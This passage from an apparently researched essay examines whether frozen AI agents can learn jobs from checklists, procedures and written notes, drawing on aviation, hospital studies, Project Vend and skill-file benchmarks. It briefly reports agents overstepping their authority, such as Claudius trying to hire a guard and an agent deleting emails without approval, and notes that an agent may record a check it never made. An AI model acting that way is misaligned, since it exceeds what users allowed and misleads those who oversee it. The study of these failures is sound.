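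It is less certain how much examples can improve a frozen model. Another commenter, who had worked on the problem for almost three years, thought that an agent's whole working life should go into its context as one long session. The commenter granted, though, that the models of 2025 gained a lot from the first few examples and little from further ones, and that very long contexts were too expensive. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Patel that simple fine-tuning (further training on a narrow set of material) with some reinforcement learning would probably solve his podcasting problems, and that companies just hadn't made it easy to use. That may well be right, but fine-tuning changes the weights, so it wouldn't show that frozen models with notes are enough.

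### Learning from records of good work

Training on records of behaviour can extract skills that nobody has written down, and the best-known evidence comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,179 support workers who answered customers' questions by text chat at a large company that sells business software. The company introduced an AI assistant in stages, so the economists could compare workers who had it with those still waiting for it. The assistant followed each chat and suggested replies, which the worker could use, edit or ignore.

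Workers with the assistant resolved 14% more problems per hour on average. Novices and low-skilled workers gained 34%, while the most experienced and skilled workers gained very little. Workers with two months' experience and the assistant did about as well as workers with more than six months' experience without it. The less skilled workers also began to write more like the most skilled. The economists saw this as suggestive evidence that the assistant was spreading knowledge that the best workers had but might not have been able to explain.

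The developers trained the assistant on past chats, labeled by how each chat had turned out and whether the worker was a top performer, and it learned which replies tended to go with success. Nobody had to explain the best workers' habits to it first. Its suggestions were ordinary sentences, so habits that these workers may never have been able to state as rules could still be put into words, one situation at a time.

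Chat support is a favourable case for this method. Unlike the papers on the TEA laser, the record of a chat contains nearly everything that passed between worker and customer. Thousands of people were doing similar work, and it was usually clear fairly soon whether they had solved the customer's problem. The editor of a single podcast produces far fewer examples, and it is harder to tell which succeeded.

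The study is of only limited help to the argument from human practice, because the assistant acquired its knowledge in training and not from a manual. Its weights could stay fixed while people used it, so a company might do well with a frozen model that it retrains from time to time. Whether the same model could have picked up the same habits by reading stored chats is a separate question. The assistant was built on an early GPT model, which could take in only a few pages at once. Current models could read hundreds of chats before answering a customer, so it is worth testing how well reading chats works compared with training on them.

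Someone also has to develop the good habits. The best support workers had learned theirs by dealing with customers, and they learned little from the assistant. In the version of the study published in 2025, the quality of their work declined slightly. When the company changes its software and customers run into new problems, old chats are of limited use until somebody has worked out what to do. An AI system could find some of the answers by trial and error and write them down, as the engineers did with the impurity in Fogbank. If the improvement lies in habits too subtle for it to describe, it would have to learn from records of its own successful chats, either by reading enough of them or through another round of training.

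## What checklists do in cockpits and hospitals

People who argue that AI need not learn on the job often point to checklists. An airline captain with thousands of hours of experience still works through a printed list before take-off, so even experts seem to rely on paper more than on memory. Checklists also suit the argument because researchers have measured their effects, at least in hospitals.

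### The crash of the Model 299

On 30 October 1935 the US Army Air Corps was testing Boeing's Model 299, a four-engined bomber, at Wright Field in Ohio. The aircraft climbed too steeply after take-off, stalled at about 300 feet, fell back onto the field and caught fire. The pilot, Ployer Hill, and Boeing's chief test pilot, Leslie Tower, both died of their injuries.

A board of officers found no fault in the engines or the structure and blamed a lock on the elevator, the part of the tail that tips the nose up or down (National Museum of the US Air Force, *Model 299 Crash*). With the lock on, the aircraft could still take off, and the pilots were unlikely to notice the problem until it was too late. The board could not rule out a faulty lock, but the co-pilot, Donald Putt, recalled that neither he nor Hill had released it (Air Force Historical Foundation, *30 Oct 1935*).

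Hill was an experienced test pilot but had never flown this model. Putt also explained that earlier aircraft used a piece of wood with a red streamer as a lock, whereas this one had its locks inside. The new design therefore removed the reminder that the old lock had provided.

Air Corps staff responded to the crash by writing checklists for take-off, flight and landing, but the idea was older. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Checklist* (2013), a 1918 handbook for the Curtiss "Jenny", a training aircraft, already had 18 items of advice, from preparing for take-off to avoiding spins. Pilots had to learn such manuals by heart, and in 1937 Britain's Royal Air Force still expected its pilots to memorise their drills. After the crash, American crews increasingly had a list to read in the cockpit.

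### Reminders and manuals

The 1918 handbook was meant to teach pilots, while a checklist is for someone who already has the knowledge but may fail to recall it at the right moment. The line "controls unlocked" could have saved the Model 299, but it would not help a passenger fly the plane. Some crews read out each item and answer it, while others set up the aircraft from memory and then use the list to catch anything they missed.

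The World Health Organization (WHO) surgical checklist is the same kind of reminder. It has 19 items, which the team confirms aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. One item checks that somebody has assessed the patient's airway. The list does not explain how to do this, because the anaesthetist knows. When the Harvard School of Public Health announced the first results, it stressed that such lists must be short and extremely simple, which leaves no room for teaching.

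The insurance company's handbook probably contains both reminders, such as "Check that the policy was in force," and instruction, such as ten pages on valuing water damage. People who argue from human practice tend to treat the two as the same. They start from the fact that experts benefit from reminders and conclude that an AI system can get its knowledge of a job from instructions, which even excellent results for checklists would not establish.

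### Catheter infections in Michigan and England

Patients in intensive care often have a catheter, a thin tube, in a large vein near the heart, and bacteria can enter the blood along it. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) reported on 103 intensive care units, nearly all in Michigan, that tried to prevent these infections. The project promoted five practices: washing hands, covering the patient and wearing full sterile clothing, cleaning the skin with the disinfectant chlorhexidine, avoiding the groin where possible, and removing catheters that patients no longer needed.

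The mean infection rate fell from 7.7 per 1,000 days of catheter use to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. The median fell from 2.7 to zero within three months, so at least half the units recorded no infections in a given quarter. The improvement lasted for a further 18 months after the units had taken part, according to AHRQ PSNet, a patient safety site run by a US government agency.

The checklist was only one part of the project. Each unit appointed a doctor and a nurse as team leaders, and the researchers coached them in conference calls every other week. Units put the supplies together on a cart and received regular figures on their own infections. Staff also stopped a colleague who skipped a step, unless it was an emergency. Doctors needed the disinfectant chlorhexidine at hand, but only 19% of the hospitals included it in their catheter kits at the start, so the researchers wrote to the chief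 executives and asked them to stock it.

Pronovost and colleagues did not test the parts separately or observe whether doctors followed the five practices, and they had no control group. Pronovost conceded to American Medical News (2007) that greater attention to the problem, rather than the particular steps, might explain the fall.

From 2009 to 2011, England tried to repeat the success in a programme called Matching Michigan. Infections in adult units fell by 60%, according to *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England*, though hospitals varied considerably in how they detected and reported them. It is unclear how much of the fall the programme caused. For *Explaining Matching Michigan*, researchers observed intensive care units, including two that had not joined. In 11 units the programme had little impact, and the main or only response was a new system for collecting infection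 data. Staff in all the observed units, including the two outside the programme, knew the recommended practices and widely used them.

This suggests that part of the English improvement would have happened anyway, and the same could be true of Michigan. Pronovost and colleagues replied that their units had started at different times and that no similarly large fall had occurred outside the state. But they had no figures from the Michigan units that did not take part.

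### Two studies of the surgical checklist

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) is the best-known study of the WHO checklist. It compared operations before and after eight hospitals introduced the checklist, in cities as different as Seattle and Ifakara, Tanzania. Many health systems adopted the checklist soon afterwards. Ontario required its hospitals to publish how often they used one, which allowed Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) to make the same comparison across 101 hospitals in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*.

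| | Eight pilot hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Patients before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Day surgery | About 10% | About 61% |
| Deaths | 1.5%, then 0.8% | 0.71%, then 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0%, then 7.0% | 3.86%, then 3.82% |

The fall in deaths in Ontario was not statistically significant, but the checklist may still have had an effect. The confidence interval runs from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase, and a true fall of 0.06 percentage points would save six lives in every 10,000 operations. Urbach and colleagues studied more than 200,000 operations, enough to rule out a fall anywhere near the halving of deaths at the pilot hospitals.

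Part of the difference may be because Ontario's figures include many minor procedures, such as eye operations, that are rarely fatal. This can't be the whole explanation, because the death rate among patients who stayed in hospital also fell only slightly, from 1.71% to 1.58%.

Surgery tends to get safer over time, which makes any new measure look better than it is in a before-and-after comparison. That trend does not explain Ontario's weak result either, because if anything it should have made the checklist look more effective. It could also have improved the pilot hospitals' results, but their study lasted less than a year, which is a short time for deaths to halve on their own. A more serious worry about the pilot study is the Hawthorne effect, in which people work more carefully because they know somebody is studying them.

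Many people blame box-ticking for the Ontario study's result. Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations once public reporting was under way. Lucian Leape, a Harvard patient safety researcher who wrote an editorial on the study, doubted such figures, as The Hospitalist reported in *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. In a Dutch hospital that Urbach and colleagues discuss, staff completed the whole list in only 39% of operations after it became mandatory. Deaths fell sharply among those patients but not among the rest. This is weaker evidence for completing the list than it seems, because surgeons are most likely to skip it in an emergency, when patients are also most likely to die.

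Training and authority may matter more than the checklist itself. The pilot hospitals each had a local leader and the support of management, and the researchers trained staff by video and visited every site. Ontario did not require team training. In HospiMedica's *Surgical Checklists Less Effective Than Previously Assumed*, Urbach said that a list may change a hospital's culture when motivated staff develop it themselves, but may not when a government imposes it. This is plausible, but the contrast between the pilot hospitals and Ontario is not clear-cut, because 97 of the 101 Ontario hospitals ran some kind of educational programme or special effort to introduce the list.

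The pilot study's results for individual hospitals are more informative than its averages. Haynes and colleagues recorded whether staff took six basic safety measures. At one of the poorer hospitals, the share of patients who received antibiotics at the right time rose from 30% to 96%, and wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. The checklist probably corrected a real omission there. At one of the richer hospitals, staff took all six measures for 94% of patients both before and after the checklist was introduced, yet complications still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Chance or the Hawthorne effect could explain this, or the benefit may have come from the conversation that the checklist prompted. None of the eight hospitals had held formal briefings before, and all had to introduce a pause in which team members gave their names and discussed what might go wrong.

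If the benefit came from the conversation, the checklist worked by drawing out what several trained people already knew. An AI agent that reads the same 19 lines alone would not get that benefit, though a developer could have several agents question each other. The authority that let a nurse in Michigan halt a procedure is easier to reproduce, because a harness can block a payment until the agent has recorded a check. But the agent may record a check it did not really make, and the same doubt arose in Ontario.

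### Flight 1549

An emergency shows more clearly what a checklist gives a crew and what the crew must supply itself. On 15 January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 hit a flock of geese at about 2,800 feet, roughly two minutes after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York. Both engines lost almost all their thrust. Three and a half minutes later, according to the FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214*, the pilots landed the aircraft on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived.

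The NTSB, the American agency that investigates air accidents, published the official account as *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010). Seventeen seconds after the birds struck, the captain asked for the checklist for a double engine failure, and the first officer already had it out. It was the right choice because no other checklist in the handbook fit the situation better. But Airbus had written it for failures above 20,000 feet, where its aircraft spend most of their time, and had not considered a version for low altitude.

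The three-page list had three parts. The first dealt mainly with restarting the engines, which makes sense for a crew with many minutes of gliding ahead. One of its early steps was to reach 300 knots so that the air would turn the engines. The aircraft never got above 214 knots after the strike, and the first officer said, "we don't have that". He spent another 30 to 40 seconds trying to restart the engines. This could not have worked because the birds had wrecked the insides of both, but nothing in the cockpit showed the damage. The crew got through about a third of the list and never reached the parts they needed, which covered speed, flaps and landing on water.

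Within about ten seconds of the strike, the captain started the auxiliary power unit, a small extra engine that supplies electricity. If the crew had followed the checklist in order, they would have run out of time before reaching this step. Starting the unit kept the flight computers in their normal mode, which protects the aircraft against stalling, and the NTSB concluded that it improved the outcome.

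He also had to decide where to land, and controllers offered him runways at two airports. In later simulations, pilots who turned back at once reached a runway in 8 of 15 attempts. Investigators ran one more attempt with a 35-second delay, to allow for recognising the problem and deciding what to do, and it failed. They concluded that the river had offered the best chance of survival.

The pilots had never practised this situation. Their airline's simulator sessions on double engine failure began at 25,000 feet, always ended with one engine restarting, and did not include landing on water. But their training had given them more general skills. The captain credited it with teaching him to keep control of the aircraft, manage the situation and land as soon as he could. The airline had also taught crews how to divide work under pressure, so the first officer ran the checklist while the captain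 flew and talked to the controllers. The captain told investigators that they had to work almost intuitively because they had no time to consult all the written guidance.

The captain's skill had limits too. He thought he was keeping to a safe speed, but in the last 200 feet the aircraft was 15 to 19 knots below the lowest speed that leaves a proper margin above a stall. It hit the water harder than he intended, which damaged the fuselage. The NTSB attributed this partly to stress and workload, and partly to a lack of training and guidance on water landings. A short checklist for double engine failures at low altitude might have helped, and the agency recommended that manufacturers write one. It also wanted checklists to let crews skip ahead, for example with a line that sends those below 3,000 feet straight to the steps that matter to them. And it asked airlines to train pilots for low-altitude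 double engine failures, so it evidently did not think a better checklist would be enough.

### A list in trained hands

The argument's first premise is that competent human work depends largely on external memory, procedures and institutions. The evidence on checklists supports a narrower claim. In the hospital studies, researchers measured the effect of giving a list to people with years of training, usually along with coaching or new rules. They did not give the list to untrained people, so we cannot tell from their figures how much of the work depends on the list and how much on the training. On Flight 1549 the list helped rather little, and parts of it wasted time.

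The pilots' training came from an institution, as did the rules for dividing work in the cockpit, which resemble the routines that firms rely on. A defender could therefore still say, correctly, that people rely on institutions. But the airline helped its pilots largely by changing what they knew and could do. In the argument about AI, that counts as learning in the weights, which documents were supposed to replace.

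A better reply for the defender is that a frozen model is not a beginner, which also weakens Patel's saxophone analogy. The model's training very likely included medical textbooks and accident reports, so it is a trained reader too. If checklists work well for trained readers, a frozen model may already have the training it needs, and the company would only have to supply the checklist.

Flight 1549 supports this reply. Nothing the pilots learned during those three and a half minutes had to last beyond the flight. They relied on abilities they already had, as a frozen model would. The first officer had only 37 hours on the A320, but he had more than 15,000 hours in total, and he found the checklist at once because he had just finished the course for this aircraft. Broad experience and a short introduction were enough. Airlines also give pilots refresher training every year, presumably in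 part because people forget what they don't use. A frozen model does not forget in this way, so it should need less refresher training.

Still, the reply shifts the argument from what people do with documents to whether training before release gives a model what pilots and surgeons get from practice. The captain, who had flown A320s for 4,765 hours, left the flaps at a lower setting than the checklist specified because he knew from experience how the aircraft's nose would sit. The NTSB found his choice reasonable. Experts gain much of their judgement about when to depart from a list by doing the job for years after qualifying, and a frozen model has no such experience in its particular workplace.

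Handling insurance claims is less demanding than flying a plane. A claims handler doesn't face emergencies as sudden as a bird strike, and an AI agent that is unsure can usually stop and ask. A model that already knows insurance in general might need only the company's own rules and a good checklist. Developers can test this by giving agents written procedures and observing how they use them, as Anthropic has done with an AI shopkeeper in Project Vend.

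## AI agents given written procedures and notes

### A shop run by an AI agent

In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an AI agent that staff nicknamed Claudius ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office. The shop began as a small refrigerator, some baskets and a self-checkout tablet. Claudius looked for suppliers, set prices, ordered stock and dealt with customers, nearly all of them Anthropic employees. Nobody had trained its model, a version of Claude, to run a shop.

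In the first phase, in spring 2025, Claudius had a note-taking tool because the shop's full history would not fit in the context window. The notes did not stop it from repeating its mistakes. An employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when 99% of the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. It also quoted prices for metal cubes without research and sold them for less than they had cost. The shop lost money, and Anthropic named learning and memory among the main problems.

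For the second phase, the company moved Claudius to newer models and rewrote its instructions based on what happened in the first. It also gave Claudius a customer database, a web browser and a stock list that always showed what each item had cost. The company added two more agents, a manager called Seymour Cash and one that designed printed merchandise. The shop opened branches in New York and London, and loss-making weeks became rare.

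Anthropic counted compulsory procedures among the most effective changes. In the first phase, when a customer asked for a new product, Claudius tended to reply at once with a low price and an early delivery date. The procedures required it to check both with its research tools first. Prices rose and waiting times grew longer, but both became realistic. The company concluded that "bureaucracy matters", because procedures and checklists give a business an institutional memory that keeps employees from making common mistakes.

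This is the argument from human practice applied to an AI agent, and the agent did benefit from the procedure. But Anthropic's staff did the learning when they watched the first phase, worked out what had gone wrong and wrote the instruction that Claudius then followed.

It is also hard to tell how much the procedure contributed. The model, the tools, the instructions and the division of work all changed, and Anthropic kept adjusting the arrangement, so the phases are not clearly separated. The procedure relied on the new research tools, and a newer model might have used them without being told to. Customers' behavior also changed, because employees grew tired of pressing for discounts. A controlled test would run the same model with the same tools, with and without the procedure.

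Not all of the new bureaucracy helped. After the manager arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. But the manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, tripled refunds and doubled store credits. Anthropic suspected that the shop made money despite the manager, which ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. Adding a second copy of the same model is a poor substitute for a surgical team's pause to talk, which brings together people who know different things.

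The procedures also did not help in situations nobody had foreseen. An engineer proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius, which had no authority to hire anyone, tried to hire an employee as a security guard for $10 an hour, less than California's minimum wage. It also believed an unsupported claim about a staff vote and announced that an employee named Mihir was now chief executive.

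Employees had to step in each time. Anthropic could write a rule against each of these mistakes, but the next prankster would try something else. A general reminder to check the law before signing an unusual contract might help more, because the onion law was probably in the model's training data and the model only failed to recall it.

### Instructions written by people

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) made the controlled comparison that isn't possible in a working shop. The benchmark has 87 tasks in eight fields, including natural science, finance and office work, and 81 of them would take a specialist at least an hour. In one task, the agent uses records of water flow to identify which river stations in the United States face flooding. Every task comes with its data and a program that marks the result as pass or fail.

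Each task also has one or more skill files. Contributors took these from public collections or wrote them from their own experience in the field, and reviewers rejected any file that gave away the answer to its task. The task instructions don't mention the files, so the agent has to notice them and decide to use them.

Li and colleagues had agents attempt each task three times without the skill files and three times with them, using the same model, harness and data. They tested 18 combinations of model and harness, for 9,396 runs in all. The average pass rate was 33.9% without the files and 50.5% with them. All 18 combinations improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

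In the flood task, a few lines in a skill file raised the pass rate from 1.9% to 68.5%. Without the file, agents improvised their own statistical methods. The file had the name of the probability distribution that American hydrologists use as a standard for floods, and instructions for fitting it. Natural science gained the most from skill files, at 28.8 points, compared with 11.6 for software engineering and 9.7 for mathematics. The gains in those two fields were probably smaller because models already learn a great deal about both in training.

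Tasks with more instructions tended to improve less. Those with up to three skill files gained 18 to 19 points, while those with four or more gained about 10. The five tasks with the longest documentation gained only 0.7 points, though five tasks are too few to establish much. On 13 of the 87 tasks the files made results worse, for instance by leading the agent to use an elaborate method when a simple one would have worked. An insurance company might therefore get better results by giving its agent the two relevant pages of its handbook rather than all of it.

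The average gain is a poor guide to ordinary jobs, because Li and colleagues chose conditions that favour the files. Reviewers discarded tasks on which the files made no measurable difference, and the files came from the best quarter of those available, by the team's own quality score. The experiment does show that frozen models can do much better work when given good instructions. They also need more than instructions, since the best combination, which used GPT-5.5, still failed about a third of the time with the files.

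### Instructions written before doing the work

Li and colleagues also tested whether agents could write the skill files themselves. For three of the combinations, one session read the task and wrote the files, but was told not to solve the task directly. A fresh session then attempted the task with only those files. Pass rates were lower than with no files, by 8.1 points for Claude Opus 4.7, 11.3 for GPT-5.5 and 11.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Files written by people had raised pass rates for the same three by 18 to 25 points.

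The sessions that wrote the files had never attempted the task and had no information about how an attempt would turn out. They could only write down what was already in the model's weights, and the session that read the files had the same weights. The result therefore doesn't prove that models cannot write useful notes. It is also little evidence against *Prosaic Continual Learning*, which proposes that a model write its notes after a task.

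Useless files would explain why performance didn't improve, but not why it fell. Part of the loss came from the experiment's design. In the Claude runs, writing the files used up effort that the task needed. One agent had already produced a correct three-dimensional model while preparing its file, but left it in a temporary folder because it had been told not to solve the task. With the other two models, the agent never opened or mentioned the files in 10 of the 12 runs that Li and colleagues examined.

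Some of the files were also bad. For a task that involved measuring a patient's vital signs from radar data, the expert's file included several cross-checks. The agent's own file had a single script instead, with limits so loose that it accepted an implausible result.

### Notes written after feedback

*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) came much closer to testing what an employee does. Its agents worked in customer service at a simulated bank, where another model played the customers. Each of the 97 tasks counted as a success only if the bank's database ended up exactly as it should. The rules were spread over about 700 policy documents, which the agents could search at any time.

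The agents without notes still had a handbook, but they did badly. Mistral Large, a model whose weights anyone can download, succeeded in 6.4% of its attempts. Finding the right page was only part of the difficulty. Even when the prompt included the relevant documents, the best models tested reached only about 40%.

Each agent attempted every task four times. After an attempt, it received feedback and wrote a rule for handling a certain kind of situation, which it could look up later. In one version of the experiment, the feedback was only whether the attempt had succeeded, so after a failure the agent could record what to avoid but not what to do instead. In the other version, an agent that failed also received the correct sequence of actions. Tablan and colleagues also gave each model the rules that the other model had written in this second version.

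| Notes available to the agent | Mistral Large | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4% | 24.8% |
| Its own, after a pass or fail | 10.3% | Not tested |
| Its own, after corrections | 17.0% | 39.7% |
| The other model's, after corrections | 28.9% | 31.4% |

The figures are the share of attempts that succeeded. Without notes, Mistral Large never solved 84 of the tasks. With notes, it solved 5 of these at least once when it learned only whether it had passed, and 22 when it received corrections that gave the right answer.

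The results of exchanging notes between models support the argument from human practice. Mistral Large did better with Claude's notes than with its own, because Claude had solved many more of the tasks while writing them. Claude also gained from the notes of a much weaker model, which had solved some tasks that Claude had not. This supports the claim in *Prosaic Continual Learning* that each new model can inherit its predecessor's notes, which is easier than handing over an experienced employee's years of practice.

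The design makes the notes look more useful than they are because it repeats the same tasks, so a correction written after a failed first attempt describes how to handle that very task. Tablan and colleagues reply that the agents did not just store answers. The simulated customer behaved a little differently each time, the agent had to recognise that a rule applied, and the rules were general enough for another model to use.

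This is a fair reply, but the results on first attempts are less encouraging. The agents attempted every task once before retrying any, so by the last tasks in that first round their notes covered most of the others. Yet on first attempts Mistral Large solved 9 of the 97 tasks with corrections, 5 with only verdicts and 6 with no notes, a difference no larger than chance would produce. The notes helped when the agent retried a task but did little for new ones. Tablan and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark, in which nearly every task depends on its own rule.

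The notes worked like a file of precedents. That could be very useful in an insurance office, where the same kinds of claim come in every week. But it falls short of the growing competence employers expect from a person.

The feedback was also better than a real bank could provide, since it was always correct and immediate. The three researchers ran each version of the experiment only once. They work for The Memory Company, which makes the memory system they tested, although they have released their data and code.

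Other experiments also suggest that the kind of feedback makes a large difference. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills*, turned records of earlier runs into skill files, varying how many of the runs had succeeded. They tested two agents on three benchmarks. In all six combinations, files based on five successes raised the pass rate and files based on five failures lowered it. On a command-line benchmark, for example, one agent passed 59% of the time without a file, 75% with a file drawn from successes and 52% with one drawn from failures. A record of failed runs rules out a few approaches without showing the agent one that works.

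In Zhong, Lu and colleagues' *SkillLearnBench* (2026), agents wrote a skill file from one example of a task and then used it on other examples. The solving agent passed about 10% of the time without a file and 74.5% with one written by a person. The best automatic method closed about 45% of that gap. Files improved over several rounds if the agent could question a "teacher" that had access to the human-written version. An agent that only reviewed its own attempts did not improve with more rounds, and its files drifted away from what the task required.

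An agent can also get feedback by running its own tests. *MUSE-Autoskill* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent from ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, that writes skill files as it works and checks them before storing them. If a file contains code, for instance, the agent can test it and repair what fails. On 75 of the SkillsBench tasks, the agent passed 47.0% of the time without skill files, 53.4% with its own and 59.7% with those written by people. Its own files therefore gave about half the benefit of the human-written ones, on many of the same tasks where unchecked files had done harm. The harnesses also differed, so checking may not explain the whole difference. Lin and colleagues were also evaluating their own product.

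### Whether notes help with new tasks

A claims handler who has dealt with a hundred claims is usually better at the next one, even if it is unlike the others. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that researchers should judge an agent's memory the same way, by whether it improves later actions rather than whether the agent can recall stored facts. This means comparing an agent that keeps its memory with an identical one whose memory is wiped before each task.

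*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that kept their experience with agents that did not, using 100 different tasks in each of five fields, including law, finance and healthcare. The tasks became gradually harder, and the agents received feedback after each one. Across three models and five fields, the agent that kept its experience scored higher in 13 of the 15 comparisons. The average improvement was about 16%.

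Skill files contributed little to the improvement. In a further test with two models and three fields, agents that started afresh each time scored 0.469 on a scale from 0 to 1. Agents that kept the earlier tasks and feedback in their context scored 0.585, and agents that could also write skill files scored 0.582. The files tended to help when an answer had to take an exact form and to hurt on open-ended questions. The improvement came from in-context learning by a frozen model, so it still supports the argument from human practice, but this kind of learning works only as long as the experience fits into the context window.

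Some of the improvement may also come from learning how answers are marked. One model's score on healthcare questions with a single correct answer rose from 32% to 86% once it could see earlier feedback. The model seems unlikely to have learned that much medicine in a hundred tasks.

Notes can also fit past tasks too closely. Piao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?*, tested six methods for improving a skill file through practice. An agent attempts some tasks, a model rewrites the file in response to the failures, and the cycle repeats. Applying the methods to six benchmarks produced 36 files, 21 of which improved the agent's work on the practice tasks. On new tasks of the same kind, 5 of the 21 files kept all of their benefit, 13 kept part of it and 3 kept none.

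One file instructed the agent to create a summary document when a task required one. After some failures, the model changed the instruction to require one every time. The pass rate rose by 5 points on the practice tasks and fell by 5 on the new ones. A trainee told "you forgot the summary" can make the same mistake, but most would soon notice that nobody wanted the extra documents.

Reading an edit was a poor way to tell whether it would help. A model called two edits to the same file harmful, although one of them raised the pass rate on new tasks by 10 points. Piao and colleagues concluded that developers have to test each edit. They used only one model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, which is well behind today's best, and a stronger model might write rules with better limits.

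Agents that control robots can store what they learn as programs, and they show the clearest transfer to different tasks. In *PyRUA-REAL* (2026), agents with a library of basic skills from earlier tasks succeeded in 40.0% of attempts at eight new tasks, compared with 21.3% without the library. The success rate rose by 50 points for stacking a toy but did not improve for three tasks, including swapping two blocks. *Explore, Execute, Evolve* (2026) reports that agents which already had a skill for a task did 5 to 12.5 points better on their first attempt, depending on the model, if they could also draw on skills from other tasks. Basic movements such as picking something up occur in many tasks, so they are easier to reuse than a bank's rule about one type of account.

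Agents can also store lessons in weights. In *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026), agents stored each lesson in a small set of additional weights, and lessons from easier tasks helped with harder ones. The kind of contest that Xu and colleagues proposed, with equal resources on both sides, could test whether lessons transfer better to new tasks as notes or as weights.

### What rewriting and summaries lose

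Notes need upkeep, as handbooks do, and this could also be left to the model. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a model revises expert skill files without feedback on how well they work. Six models each received the files with an instruction to find problems and improve the files, then revised their own revisions, thirty times in all. Agents built on the same models then used the revised files.

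The first revision lowered the pass rate on SkillsBench by 7.1 points on average. After thirty revisions, the loss was 14.6 points, and all six models did worse than with the original files. On a test of medical calculations, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 78.7%, below the 81.1% the models achieved with no file.

To find out what had gone missing, Guo and colleagues had each model write ten files on the same topic without seeing the expert's, then checked which of the expert's points appeared in them. Points that appeared in all ten survived the thirty revisions 84.2% of the time, compared with 23.1% for points that appeared in none. The models had mostly removed what they would not have written themselves. When Guo and colleagues restored the points that only the expert had supplied, the agents regained most of the performance they had lost on SkillsBench.

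This also helps to explain why files that agents wrote before doing any work were of so little use, since they could hardly contain anything else. Jiang and colleagues found that skill files supplied a missing fact in only 4.5% of the cases they classified, and mostly helped by keeping the agent to a reliable sequence of steps. The two findings are compatible because the files Jiang and colleagues studied came from agents' own runs, not from experts. Such files work much like a pilot's checklist, while an expert's file can also teach the agent something it didn't know.

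One revision did about half of the damage. Few companies would let a model revise their handbook thirty times without checking the results, but asking it to tidy the handbook up once is quite ordinary. The lines most at risk are those that look odd to anyone who does not know the reason for them. For example, a claims handbook may include "Ask for photographs of the back door" because of a fraud ten years ago. An experienced colleague might remember the fraud, but a model has only the instruction, without the reason for it.

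Compaction carries a similar risk because the summary replaces the original record. Zahn and Chana (2026) explain in *Facts as First Class Objects* that summaries tend to keep the general pattern and drop exact figures and exceptions. For instance, a summary may record that a drug works against several related targets but omit the measurements that show which one it works on best.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied compaction in agents that worked for hours. In one test, an agent had to rebuild a program from scratch and obey three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, one of the three rules was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth.

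The agents' scores hardly showed this. Starting compaction early or late made no clear difference for two models with million-token context windows. The agents kept their work on disk and could read it again, so they lost little that the benchmark measured. On one benchmark, though, an older model scored about 0.60 with late compaction and 0.38 with early compaction. Saving the complete record to disk did not raise any model's score, perhaps because an agent has no reason to look for something it has forgotten.

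Real users rely more on instructions that exist only in the conversation. In records of real coding sessions, Salle and colleagues found that summaries dropped instructions about how to work, or what to leave alone, about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) reports that at most 28.6% of such side conditions survived in real coding sessions. In one of its examples, an agent continues its task after compaction and deletes ten emails without approval, even though the user had asked it to get approval first.

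A better harness could prevent much of this by copying the user's conditions into a short file and loading that file after every compaction. *Lost in Context Compaction* proposes something similar. Employees forget instructions too, but they usually remember one like "don't delete anything without asking me" because they understand what would happen if they ignored it.

### Who has to write the notes

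An agent can write notes but often lacks a reliable way to find out what to put in them. In the experiments where notes helped most, that information came from outside the model, through an expert, a correction or a test that the agent could run. Human trainees are similar in that they also need someone to point out their mistakes.

How far a company can rely on an agent's own notes therefore depends on the feedback its work provides. Software suits this well, because the agent can usually find out quickly whether a program runs. Insurance is harder, because an auditor may not find a wrong payment until months later, and a customer whose claim the agent wrongly rejected may never complain. But if senior staff already review some decisions, their corrections are a good source of notes. Every copy of the agent can read a correction made once, while a human team would have to pass it on from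 colleague to colleague.

The agent still has to work out how widely a correction applies. A supervisor who says "you should have asked for a second estimate" may mean only this claim, all storm damage, or every bill above a certain amount. A person can start with a rough idea and adjust it over the next twenty claims without putting it into words. A frozen model needs a written rule or enough examples in its context, and somebody has to notice when the rule is too broad.

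Better models will probably write better rules, as the newer model in Lorica's account did with its ten files. Until they do reliably, an insurer could test each proposed rule on last year's claims before adopting it. It could also bar the agent from deleting any line that staff wrote.

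## What practice adds to instructions, and how people with amnesia work

Good instructions can make an AI agent much better at a job, but a new employee usually stops needing them eventually. Psychologists know a good deal about how this happens. They have also studied people with severe amnesia, whose situation is the closest human parallel to that of a frozen model.

### From instructions to skill

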